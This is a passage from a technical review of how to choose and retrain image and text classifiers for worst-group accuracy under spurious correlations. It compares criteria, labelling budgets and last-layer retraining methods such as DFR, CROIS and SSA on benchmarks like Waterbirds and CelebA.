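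Sleeping Expert, the algorithm that could do worse with 260 points, picks among predictors at random, which makes the criterion noisier. Even with 26,000 points, tuning the algorithm by worst-group loss helped the worst group only slightly and raised total loss substantially. Zhang and colleagues advise tuning for the metric that matters when there is enough validation data, and say total loss is often more reliable when there isn't.

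That advice doesn't carry over to data with a strong spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 76.0% when tuned by WGA on 60 images, but only 62.5% when tuned by average accuracy on the full validation set, which is twenty times larger. WGA gave the better result even though it is a noisy criterion on so few images. Total loss is the better choice only if its bias does less harm than the noise in WGA, and on Waterbirds and CelebA that bias is very large.

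### Averaging the worst few groups

The minimum becomes a worse criterion as the number of groups grows. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, propose averaging the $M$ lowest group accuracies instead. With the accuracies in increasing order, $\mathrm{acc}_{(1)}\le\mathrm{acc}_{(2)}\le\dots$, the score is

$$\mathrm{WGA}_M=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{acc}_{(j)} .$$

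At $M=1$ this is ordinary WGA, and when $M$ equals the number of groups it is the mean over all of them.

Mussard and colleagues built their datasets by redrawing photographs in various visual styles, such as Chinese art or autumn leaves. With $K$ classes and $K$ styles there are $K^2$ groups, and in the training data each class appears mostly in one style. The validation and test sets are balanced. To compare criteria, they trained with group balancing by discarding and ran 50 trials of each hyperparameter search. The table shows test WGA with 64 groups, averaged over ten selections of classes and styles with five seeds each.

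| Dataset | Selected by average accuracy | Selected by WGA | Selected by mean of the worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants (PLT-NET) | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images (RESISC) | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing models by their average accuracy on the worst three groups did better than choosing by worst-group accuracy (WGA) on five of the six datasets, by four points on average over all six. Only the gains on birds and plants are more than twice their standard error. With 16 groups, the worst-three average did better on three datasets and worse on three. With four groups, it leaves out only the best group, so it is close to average accuracy on a balanced set.

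Average accuracy also beat WGA on four of the six datasets with 64 groups. This is consistent with the results from Waterbirds and CelebA, because here the average weights every group equally and the training method has already balanced the groups.

Part of the gain may come from the search rather than from the final choice. Mussard and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to pick each new combination of settings. On difficult datasets, WGA was often close to zero whatever the settings, and such scores cannot guide the search. A user with a fixed grid might gain less.

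They also model why the minimum falls. If group accuracies vary independently around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, they estimate the expected minimum over $K^2$ groups as $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\log K^2}$. For 64 groups, that is 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. This approximation overstates the drop for normally distributed accuracies, whose expected minimum is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. Some of the fall is also real, because a larger collection of groups is more likely to include a difficult one.

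### How many labels to collect

The number of labelled examples in the smallest group is what matters, not the size of the validation set. The table shows how many are needed at 85% accuracy, and how many examples would have to be labelled in total to find that many waterbirds on land, if the data has the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set.

| Standard error | Examples needed in the group | Labels if drawn from all birds | Labels if drawn from waterbirds only |
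|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 51 | 4,400 | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 142 | 12,200 | 2,800 |
| 2 points | 319 | 27,300 | 6,300 |

Because the class labels are already known, sampling at random within the rare class cuts the group-labeling work by more than three quarters and keeps the estimate for each of that class's groups unbiased. The other class needs a separate sample.

About 50 examples per group are enough to rule out models that rely heavily on the shortcut, which cause most of the selection loss. About 150 are enough to distinguish candidates that differ by five or six points. Results from JTT and *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* suggest that even 10 or so are well worth using, but with so few, it helps to compare fewer candidates and add average accuracy to the score.

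Combining several attributes quickly produces groups too small to use for choosing a model. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes dataset with 5,000 patients for evaluation, of whom 620 are women over 80 and only six are Hispanic women over 80. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other". *meval* lets users set a minimum group size. In model selection, however, if a group is dropped, a candidate model can fail on it completely without lowering its score.

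The structured regression approach instead estimates all the groups together, so that small groups borrow information from similar larger ones. It was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. But when there is a spurious correlation, pooling can largely hide the failures that group labels are supposed to reveal. Suppose a model classifies 5 of 7 waterbirds on land correctly (71%), and its average accuracy is 97%. Adding ten imaginary examples at the average accuracy, a common way to stabilize estimates from small samples, raises the estimate for this group to 86%. It is better to borrow from groups where the shortcut also fails.

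Candidates whose scores differ by less than the standard error of the difference are practically tied. A reasonable tiebreaker is the mean of the worst few groups or average accuracy. Filtering by an average first risks losing the better candidates, as in Mansouri's experiment. For claims about particular groups, the intervals should also allow for the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With four groups, the 1.96 in the interval becomes 2.50.

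Because the selected model's validation score is biased upwards, reporting its worst-group accuracy (WGA) requires a separate test set with group labels. Test WGA is still biased downwards because it is the minimum of several noisy group accuracies. One can avoid this bias by identifying the worst group on the validation set and measuring that group's accuracy on the test set, though this overestimates WGA if another group is actually the worst. Group labels used for training can't also serve as independent validation data.

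### Choosing which examples to label

Active labelling, which uses earlier labels to choose the next example to label, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to choose a model by average accuracy. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced CODA, which starts from where the candidate models agree or disagree, then selects the example whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. Across 26 tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

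Kay and colleagues report no such result for WGA, because they judged their method, CODA, by accuracy and left other metrics to future research. On CivilComments, CODA's cumulative shortfall in accuracy over the first 100 labels was 2.3 times that of random sampling. The most accurate candidate was right on 98% of the majority class and 54% of the minority class, so even a perfect search for accuracy would have found a model that someone selecting by WGA would probably reject.

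When models are compared by accuracy, an example on which all candidates make the same prediction can't change their order, so it doesn't need a label. This shortcut doesn't work for every metric. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) reports 108 comparisons in which labeling only the examples with disagreement settled every choice when models were chosen by accuracy, but none when the metric also took into account each model's confidence in its predictions.

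WGA has a similar problem. In this invented example, two candidates have 20 labelled examples in each of two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 70% |
| Candidate B | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Candidate A, 20 more examples in group 1 | 34 of 40 | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Candidate B, 20 more examples in group 1 | 36 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 75% |

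Both candidates classify all 20 additional examples correctly, yet adding them reverses the ranking. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) identifies the same difficulty in training. When the goal is to minimize worst-group error, the learner has to estimate each classifier's actual error on every group, not just the differences between classifiers.

*Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) offers the closest method to what a user would need. It searches for the group on which one fixed model is least accurate. After $r$ correct predictions on $N$ labeled examples from a group, it models the accuracy on that group with a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+r,\ \beta+N-r)$ distribution, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the prior. At each step it draws one value from every group's distribution, labels a random example from the group with the lowest draw,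 and updates that group's distribution. Labels therefore go mainly to groups that may be the worst.

This method can't be used unchanged to choose by WGA, for two reasons. The candidates can have different worst groups, so labels that are informative for one may be of little use for another. Also, Ji and colleagues know each example's group in advance and collect its class label, whereas a user with spurious attributes usually knows the class and has to find out the group. Their formula for estimating all group accuracies well is also unsuitable, because it makes each group's number of labels proportional to $\sqrt{p_g\theta_g(1-\theta_g)}$, where $\theta_g$ is the group's accuracy, and so gives more labels to larger groups.

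Studies of active labelling for training report worst-group results. *Introspective Self-play* improved the mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, but it did so by choosing training examples rather than choosing among finished models. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) reports recall on the worst subgroup, but the smallest subgroup in its hate-speech data has only one test document, so recall there can only be 0% or 100%.

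## How to spend a small set of group labels

A user with a few hundred group-labelled examples can use them to rank candidate models, set the threshold between two classes, refit the network's last layer, or train a second network to predict the groups of the training examples. The last three uses differ in how many parameters they fit. A threshold is a single number, the last layer of ResNet-50 (the image network in most of these studies) has about 2,000 weights per class, and a group predictor has millions of parameters.

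Evaluating a model on labels used to fit part of it overestimates its performance. ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier on that many features can split almost any set of 2,049 images into two classes, however they are labelled. Without a penalty on its weights, it would reach 100% accuracy on a few hundred images even if their labels were random. On Waterbirds, Nguyen and colleagues found that a last layer fitted on about 480 images had a worst-group loss of 0.18 on those images and 0.39 on the test set. With about 1,440 images, the losses were 0.25 and 0.27.

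Fitting on some of the labels and judging on the rest avoids this bias, but it leaves fewer labels for each job.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The idea is that an ERM network does learn to recognize the birds, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background. If so, a new last layer is enough. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* describes the procedure:

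1. Train a network with ERM on the training set, without group labels, and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Split the group-labelled validation set into two halves.
3. From one half, take every example of the smallest group and equally many random examples of each other group. This gives about 66 images per group on Waterbirds and 92 on CelebA.
4. Run these images through the frozen network once and store their features.
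5. Fit a logistic regression on the stored features for each of several penalty strengths, and keep the strength that does best on the other half.
6. Average the results over ten random draws of the balanced set.

With $\phi(x)$ for the frozen features and $B$ for the balanced set, each fit solves

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(w^\top\phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

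The spurious attribute no longer predicts the class in $B$, so putting weight on features that only describe the background does not help predict the class. The penalty $\gamma$ is needed because there are far more weights than images.

As with automatic feature reweighting, trying each further setting requires only a small linear fit. Trying ten regularization strengths with ten draws each takes 100 fits and no further network training. If the logistic regression runs until it converges, there is also no stopping epoch to choose.

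Even this search may be unnecessary. *Towards Last-layer Retraining* also tests a version of DFR that uses a fixed penalty and draws equally often from each group instead of discarding examples. Its mean WGA over the four standard datasets was 83.0%, the same as the mean of the published DFR results. It did better on Waterbirds and CivilComments but worse on CelebA and MultiNLI.

Group balance in the fitting set matters. In the paper's experiments on CelebA, replacing three quarters of the 92 blond men with blond women, while keeping the total constant, lowered WGA from 88.7% to 78.2%.

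DFR can't add anything that the frozen features lack. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data and examined why it works. They concluded that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy but the resulting classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Fitting the last layer on every label

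CROIS (classifier retraining on independent splits), from Nguyen and colleagues, retrains the last layer with group DRO. On the same Waterbirds features, group DRO reached a WGA of 90.2%, compared with 87.1% for reweighting the groups and 81.1% for discarding examples until the groups were equal in size. Group DRO's advantage was larger on the two text datasets.

By default, CROIS uses half of the group-labelled validation set to fit the last layer and half to select the model. With default hyperparameters, it reached 90.9% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA.

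When they had a fifth of the validation labels or fewer, Nguyen and colleagues considered a further split wasteful. They fitted the last layer on all the labels and chose its weight decay, learning rate and batch size by WGA on the same examples, which is the double use described above. This criterion is weak because a twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set has only seven waterbirds on land, so many settings could tie at 100%. They relied on strong regularization to prevent overfitting, and for this smallest set they used a weight decay of 10, the highest value they tried. They report WGA on the separate test set, so the double use doesn't inflate it.

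The labelled examples must be new to the network, because images it has memorized show little of the failure that the new last layer is supposed to correct. Nguyen and colleagues got a WGA of 75.2% on Waterbirds when they refitted the last layer on images the network had already trained on, and 89.6% when they set aside 30% of the training set for refitting. In the second experiment, the ERM network correctly classified every image it had trained on, but only 8 of the 18 held-out images of waterbirds on land.

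### Predicting the missing group labels

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the labels to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute. It combines the predicted attribute with the known class to guess the group of every training example, then trains a new classifier with group DRO on the guessed groups.

The attribute predictor trains on half of the group-labelled examples and on unlabelled ones, with its own confident predictions as their labels. Small groups can be underrepresented among these because the network's predictions become confident for the large groups first. With 993 labelled CelebA images, blond men made up only 0.7% of the confident predictions. To correct this, Nam and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about equally. With these thresholds, blond men made up 29.5% of the examples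 used, and the predictor's accuracy on them rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

Nam and colleagues divide the training set into three parts and guess the groups in each part with a network trained on the other two, so that the network doesn't just confirm its own guesses.

The table compares Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) with CROIS and with JTT, which uses the same labels only to choose among candidate models. The middle columns give test WGA, and the last column gives the approximate number of labelled examples in the smallest group.

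| Labelled images | JTT | SSA | CROIS | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 1,199 | 86.7% | 89.0% | 90.9% | 133 |
| Waterbirds, 240 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 27 |
| Waterbirds, 120 | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 13 |
| Waterbirds, 60 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 7 |
| CelebA, 19,867 | 81.1% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 182 |
| CelebA, 3,973 | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 36 |
| CelebA, 1,987 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% | 18 |
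| CelebA, 993 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 8 |

In every row, using the group labels for training gave a higher WGA than using them only for selection. The gap was 11 to 12 points with 60 Waterbirds labels. Most differences between SSA and CROIS are too small to matter, given standard deviations of around one point across three runs. CROIS needed class labels for the full validation set because it used average accuracy on that set to select the network.

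SSA takes much more computation than CROIS, which needs one ERM network and a few linear fits. On one older GPU, SSA's three attribute predictors took nine hours on Waterbirds, and the final classifier took another 2.3 hours. But SSA trains the whole final network on the guessed groups, so it may help where the ERM features are too poor for a new last layer to work.

SSA also uses some labels twice. Nam and colleagues tune the final classifier by WGA on all the labelled examples, half of which trained the attribute predictor. The bias should be smaller than in CROIS, because the final classifier never trains on those examples.

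The size of the smallest group again matters more than the total number of labels. Nguyen and colleagues also refitted the last layer on a random tenth of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images, five or six of which showed waterbirds on land. WGA was 83.5%, compared with 87.8% when they used 60 validation images, seven of which showed waterbirds on land. The comparison isn't exact, since they tuned the settings only for the 60-image set. But when they discarded the extra examples of the larger groups before refitting, WGA changed by about one point on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

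### Selective last-layer finetuning

*Towards Last-layer Retraining* proposes selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which does not train on group labels. SELF starts from an ERM network and a held-out set without group labels. The version that worked best overall selects the held-out examples on which the network's predicted distribution differs most from that of an earlier checkpoint from the same run. It then obtains class labels for these examples and continues training the last layer on them with the classes balanced.

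The reasoning is that the two checkpoints rely on the spurious feature to different degrees, so they should disagree most where that feature points to the wrong class. The method doesn't require knowing which checkpoint relies on it more. This helps on CivilComments, where the ERM network's WGA fell during training, contrary to JTT's assumption.

Group labels on the other half of the validation set are used to choose among 27 combinations of the number of selected examples (20, 100 or 500), the learning rate (three values) and the early checkpoint (three options). The table gives test WGA, with CivilComments divided into four coarse groups. In the second row, examples are selected at random instead of by the disagreement rule.

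| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| SELF with random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| DFR, fixed penalty | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The paper also reports that SELF still works with only 1% of the validation group labels (six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA) and holds up better than DFR with so few.

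Six labels can't rank candidates by their true WGA. A random draw of six from the Waterbirds validation set has about a 50% chance of containing no waterbird on land, and the 99 CelebA images have a 40% chance of containing no blond man. SELF still works with so few labels, probably because most of its 27 combinations give similar results. On Waterbirds, the held-out images also help, because half of them show birds on the wrong background. Retraining the last layer on all of these images with balanced classes gave 92.6% without any group labels.

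### Rescaling the class scores

The smallest change that group labels can make is to shift the boundary between classes. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, leave the trained network alone and multiply its score for each class by a constant:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\ s_c\,p_c(x).$$

The constants $s_c$ are chosen to give the highest worst-group accuracy on the group-labelled validation set. With two classes, only the ratio $r$ between the constants matters. If the score for blond hair counts $r$ times as much as the score for other hair, the classifier predicts blond whenever its probability exceeds $1/(1+r)$. With $r=4$, the threshold falls from 50% to 20%.

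On CelebA, adjusting this one number raised the WGA of an ERM network from 34.5% to 82.8%. On Waterbirds the gain was much smaller, from 76.3% to 81.6%. The difference comes from which groups the networks get wrong. On CelebA, blond men do far worse than any other group, so a lower threshold for blond hair helps them a lot, and the other groups can lose some accuracy without lowering the WGA. On Waterbirds, ERM does badly on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so a threshold that helps the first group hurts the second.

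Seo and Han's second version handles this better. It groups the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and chooses separate constants for each cluster. This raised WGA on Waterbirds to 89.3%, but each cluster then has only a twentieth of the labels. The table shows test WGA on CelebA for the smaller network, ResNet-18, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Labelled images | Blond men, approximately | One set of constants | Constants for each cluster |
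|---|---|---|---|
| 19,867 | 182 | 82.8% ± 3.3 | 88.7% ± 0.9 |
| 9,934 | 91 | 83.3% ± 3.7 | 86.9% ± 2.0 |
| 1,987 | 18 | 82.4% ± 4.3 | 84.4% ± 6.3 |
| 199 | 2 | 79.2% ± 10.3 | 60.4% ± 14.4 |

The single set of constants lost less than four points on average with 1% of the labels, but the standard deviation was ten points, so an individual user could do much worse.

Rescaling also helps when added to other methods. It raised JTT's WGA on CelebA from 75.1% to 82.9% and group DRO's from 88.4% to 89.7%. Seo and Han list average accuracies beside these results, but they chose different constants to maximize those, so no single classifier reaches both numbers.

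### Refit first, rank second

When a user plans to replace the last layer, the original network's WGA may be the wrong number for ranking candidates. A low WGA can mean that the network never learned to recognize birds, or only that its last layer relies too much on the background. A new last layer fixes only the second problem, so *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refits the last layer of every candidate before ranking them.

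Let $\theta_t$ be the frozen network saved at step $t$, $f_t$ its original classifier and $h_t$ the refitted last layer. The two rankings select

$$t_{\text{before}}=\arg\max_t\ \mathrm{WGA}_{\text{val}}(f_t\circ\theta_t),\qquad t_{\text{after}}=\arg\max_t\ \mathrm{WGA}_{\text{val}}(h_t\circ\theta_t).$$

ProME produces its candidates in a single training run. After five epochs of ordinary training, it measures how much closer each training example's features are to its own class average than to the other class's average. It splits the training set at the median of this margin and continues training with a penalty for unequal losses in the two halves. Examples that contradict the shortcut should fall mostly in the low-margin half. The run saves checkpoints at fixed intervals, plus the checkpoint with the highest WGA before refitting.

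For each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues then fit a DFR-style last layer on the group-labelled validation set, choosing the penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation. They refit with the chosen strength on the full validation set and compute WGA on that same set. They keep the checkpoint with the highest WGA.

The same validation examples are used to fit the last layer and to rank the checkpoints. A checkpoint can therefore score well because its features make those examples easy to fit, rather than because the features work on new examples. This doesn't inflate the reported WGA, since the test set is separate, but it can lead to a worse choice of checkpoint. Ranking checkpoints on the predictions for the left-out fifths, which cross-validation computes anyway, largely avoids the problem.

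#### Evidence for the new ranking

Wang and colleagues don't rank the same checkpoints both ways and compare the winners. Their closest evidence comes from three experiments.

On CelebA, refitting a single saved checkpoint gave a WGA of 86.9%. Refitting several and choosing among them gave 89.3% for checkpoints saved at fixed intervals and 89.9% for random ones. This supports having more than one candidate, but ranking the checkpoints before refitting might have selected the same ones.

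On Waterbirds, they compared four variants of the training stage over three seeds:

| Variant | WGA before refitting | WGA after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by the margin of a separate, fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Refitting reduced the spread from 12.2 points to 1.3, and the same variant ranked first before and after. In a further run with one seed, however, splitting by loss had the highest WGA before refitting (85.4%) but reached only 86.3% afterwards, and two variants that split by margin overtook it, rising from about 72% to more than 91%.

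Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly by refitting the last layer for 18 checkpoints of one Waterbirds run. They fitted on 30% of the training set and ranked the checkpoints on the standard validation set, so no example was used for both. The table shows some of the checkpoints.

| Epoch | Validation WGA before refitting | Validation WGA after refitting | Test WGA after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
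| 1 | 13.5% | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 40.6% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 89.7% |
| 131 | 55.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| 150 | 60.2% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| 250 | 59.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% |

Ranking checkpoints before refitting selects epoch 150, with a test WGA of 89.4%. Ranking them after refitting selects epoch 20 or 50, with 89.5% or 89.7%. Average validation accuracy selects epoch 131, with 89.6%. Ranking after refitting is therefore at most 0.3 points better than ranking before it here. The gain can be larger when the candidates come from different training methods, as in the one-seed reversal.

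#### The rise from 83.9% to 87.0%

ProME's mean WGA over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. GSR retrains the last layer, weighting examples based on their estimated influence. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of ranking after refitting, because the two methods also train differently and Wang and colleagues took the GSR results from the original GSR paper.

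Most of the rise comes from CivilComments, where ProME led GSR by 7.0 points, compared with 2.3 on CelebA and 0.2 on Waterbirds. Published results for DFR on CivilComments vary by more than 7.0 points, from 70.1% in Wang and colleagues' table to 78.8% in *Towards Last-layer Retraining*, so differences in set-up could account for much of ProME's lead on that dataset.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on Waterbirds, fitting the last layer on validation data gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 73.8% for training data. They attribute the gap to the training set having only 56 waterbirds on land. But CROIS reached 87.8% with only seven such images, none of which had been used to train the network, so the network's memorization of its training data is probably the larger cause.

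### Which use suits how many labels

The ranges below are numbers of labelled examples in the smallest group. They are rough because these studies use different networks and tuning, and nearly all the evidence on small label sets comes from Waterbirds and CelebA.

If the smallest group has only two or three labeled examples, the labels can support very few decisions. When one class contains the worst-performing group and the other class is accurate enough to lose some accuracy, it is reasonable to use the labels to set a single threshold. Otherwise it is safer to retrain the last layer without group labels, as SELF does, and use the labels only to rule out a candidate that clearly fails.

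With about 7 to 35 group-labelled examples, the evidence favours using all of them to fit the last layer with a strong penalty. Cross-validation is a better way to choose the penalty than accuracy on the fitted examples, as long as every fold contains examples from the smallest group. SSA does about as well in this range but takes longer to train, so it is worth using mainly when refitting the last layer works poorly.

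If the smallest group has more than about 100 examples, the labelled set is large enough to fit on one half and select on the other, as DFR and CROIS do by default. It is then worth refitting several checkpoints before choosing one, since each additional checkpoint requires only one pass over the labelled images and a few linear fits.

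## Choosing with class labels only

Every validation set has class labels, and they support better criteria than average accuracy. Write $\mathrm{acc}_c$ for the accuracy on class $c$ and $C$ for the number of classes. Three criteria need nothing else:

- Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of the class accuracies, $\min_c \mathrm{acc}_c$.
- Balanced accuracy is their mean, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \mathrm{acc}_c$.
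- The class difference is the mean of $|\mathrm{acc}_c-\mathrm{acc}_{c'}|$ over all pairs of classes. Lower is better.

Rare classes count as much as common ones in all three. A CelebA model that never predicts blond hair has an average accuracy of about 85%, but its worst-class accuracy is 0% and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### The benchmark of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They also tested selection criteria by using each one to choose a stopping point in every training run from the validation results, then comparing the test WGA at that point with the best test WGA in that run. The table shows the mean selection loss in points, with standard deviations for the two single datasets. The first column of numbers covers six datasets they picked as representative.

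| Criterion | Six datasets | All 12 datasets | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 0.8 ± 1.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 ± 5.4 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |
| Class difference | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 ± 9.1 | 2.4 ± 4.8 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 13.4 ± 10.4 | 2.6 ± 3.5 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 6.7 | 12.2 ± 10.3 | 2.6 ± 6.1 |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 | 18.6 ± 12.0 | 7.2 ± 11.7 |

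Worst-class accuracy had the smallest average loss. On CelebA it lost more, and the standard deviation across runs was larger than the mean. Since a loss can't be negative, this indicates that many runs lost little while some lost far more than five points.

The class difference did much worse over all 12 datasets because it lost 27.2 points on NICO++, which has 60 classes. A network that has learned almost nothing is about equally bad on every class, so its class difference is small. That probably made very early stopping points look good.

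AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank one class above the other. It doesn't depend on the threshold that separates the classes, so it doesn't reflect failures caused by a badly placed threshold. F1 combines accuracy on a class with precision, the share of predictions of that class that are correct. A model that predicts blond hair more often usually recognizes more blond men, but it also makes more false predictions of blond hair, which lower its F1.

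Selecting by worst-class accuracy involves the same trade-off. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data and a model is 90% accurate on both classes, half of its predictions of the rare class are wrong. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between WGA and worst-class precision, and they warn that this matters in medical diagnosis.

These losses are relative to the best test result, so they include sampling noise that a user with group labels would also face. They also cover only the choice of a stopping point within a run. When hyperparameters are also being chosen, Yang and colleagues report that using worst-class accuracy instead of validation WGA lowered test WGA by less than two points on average. On Waterbirds, they also selected models by test WGA itself, which gives the best result any criterion could achieve. Selecting by worst-class accuracy instead lowered test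 WGA by 0.8 points for JTT and 0.2 for LfF, and made no difference for ERM and CVaR DRO.

### What a class accuracy reveals about its groups

A class's accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the class:

$$\mathrm{acc}_c=\sum_{g\in c} w_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g,\qquad \sum_{g\in c}w_g=1 .$$

The lowest group accuracy can't be above the average for its class, so WGA never exceeds worst-class accuracy. In the other direction, even if all of a class's errors fall in one group, that group's error rate is limited:

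$$1-\mathrm{acc}_g\ \le\ \frac{1-\mathrm{acc}_c}{w_g}.$$

On the standard Waterbirds validation set, each group makes up half of its class, so a worst-class accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 80% accuracy in every group of that set. In CelebA, blond men make up only 5.7% of the blond people in the training set and 6.0% in the validation set. A model could therefore misclassify every blond man in the validation set and still reach 94% accuracy on blond hair.

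Class accuracy can then rank two models in the wrong order. In this invented example, 5.7% of blond people are men, and both models are 95% accurate on people who aren't blond.

| | Blond women | Blond men | All blond people | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 45% | 92.2% | 45% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 89.7% | 85% |

Worst-class accuracy, balanced accuracy and the class difference all select model A, with a selection loss of 40 points. With these shares, a model must gain more than 16 points on blond men to offset a loss of one point on blond women.

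Worst-class accuracy is still better for choosing models than average accuracy here. Raising accuracy on blond men from 47.2% (ERM) to 81.1% (JTT) adds 1.9 points to accuracy on the blond class but only 0.3 points to average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is also less noisy than WGA. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 points for the 3,056 blond people in CelebA's validation set and 2.6 points for the 182 blond men.

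The small loss on Waterbirds depends on its unusual validation set. Compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that is 90% accurate in every group:

| | Worst-class accuracy, standard validation set | Worst-class accuracy, training mix | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| 90% in every group | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the validation set is a random part of the training data, worst-class accuracy would select the classifier that ignores the birds. The class difference doesn't help choose between the classifiers on either validation set, because it is practically zero for both.

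### Why it often works anyway

On many datasets, the worst group belongs to the rare class, and the model does badly on that whole class. Choosing by average accuracy can still favour such a model, but choosing by worst-class accuracy rules it out without group labels.

CelebA largely fits this description. Seo and Han's threshold experiment showed that much of the failure on blond men comes from predicting blond hair too rarely, which also lowers accuracy on blond women.

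The benchmark supports this explanation. The table covers the ten datasets with attribute labels. Cramér's V measures how closely attribute and class are linked in a dataset, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The shares of the rarest class follow from the imbalance that Yang and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Rarest class, approximate share | Cramér's V | Loss with average accuracy | Loss with worst-class accuracy |
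|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 10% | 0.03 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 10% | 0.01 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | 15% | 0.31 | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | 18% | 0.19 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| CXRMultisite | 2% | 0.32 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | 23% | 0.87 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| NICO++ | 60 similar classes | 0.20 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 0.15 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MetaShift | 44% | 0.41 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

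Choosing models by worst-class accuracy brought the largest gains on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes for predicting whether a patient dies. Both datasets have a rare class. This criterion can miss spurious correlations, but these datasets have almost none because attribute and class are barely linked.

The other two of the 12 datasets have no attribute labels, so WGA on them is the same as worst-class accuracy. This makes worst-class accuracy look slightly better as a selection criterion than it is. Without these two datasets, its average loss rises from 2.4 to 2.6 points.

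#### Balanced classes

When classes are the same size, balanced accuracy is identical to average accuracy. On MultiNLI, whose three classes are almost equal in size, choosing by either one lost 3.7 points. Worst-class accuracy can still help if the model does worse on one class, but there is less to gain. It saved 1.8 points on MultiNLI and 0.4 on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs.

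#### A small group in every class

CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from two hospital systems. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. A classifier that recognized only the source of the image would be 90% accurate on both classes and always wrong on the two small groups. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy lost 6.9 points on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 10.7, and was barely better than choosing by average accuracy. Pneumonia is very rare in the data, so class imbalance alone is not enough to make worst-class accuracy a good criterion.

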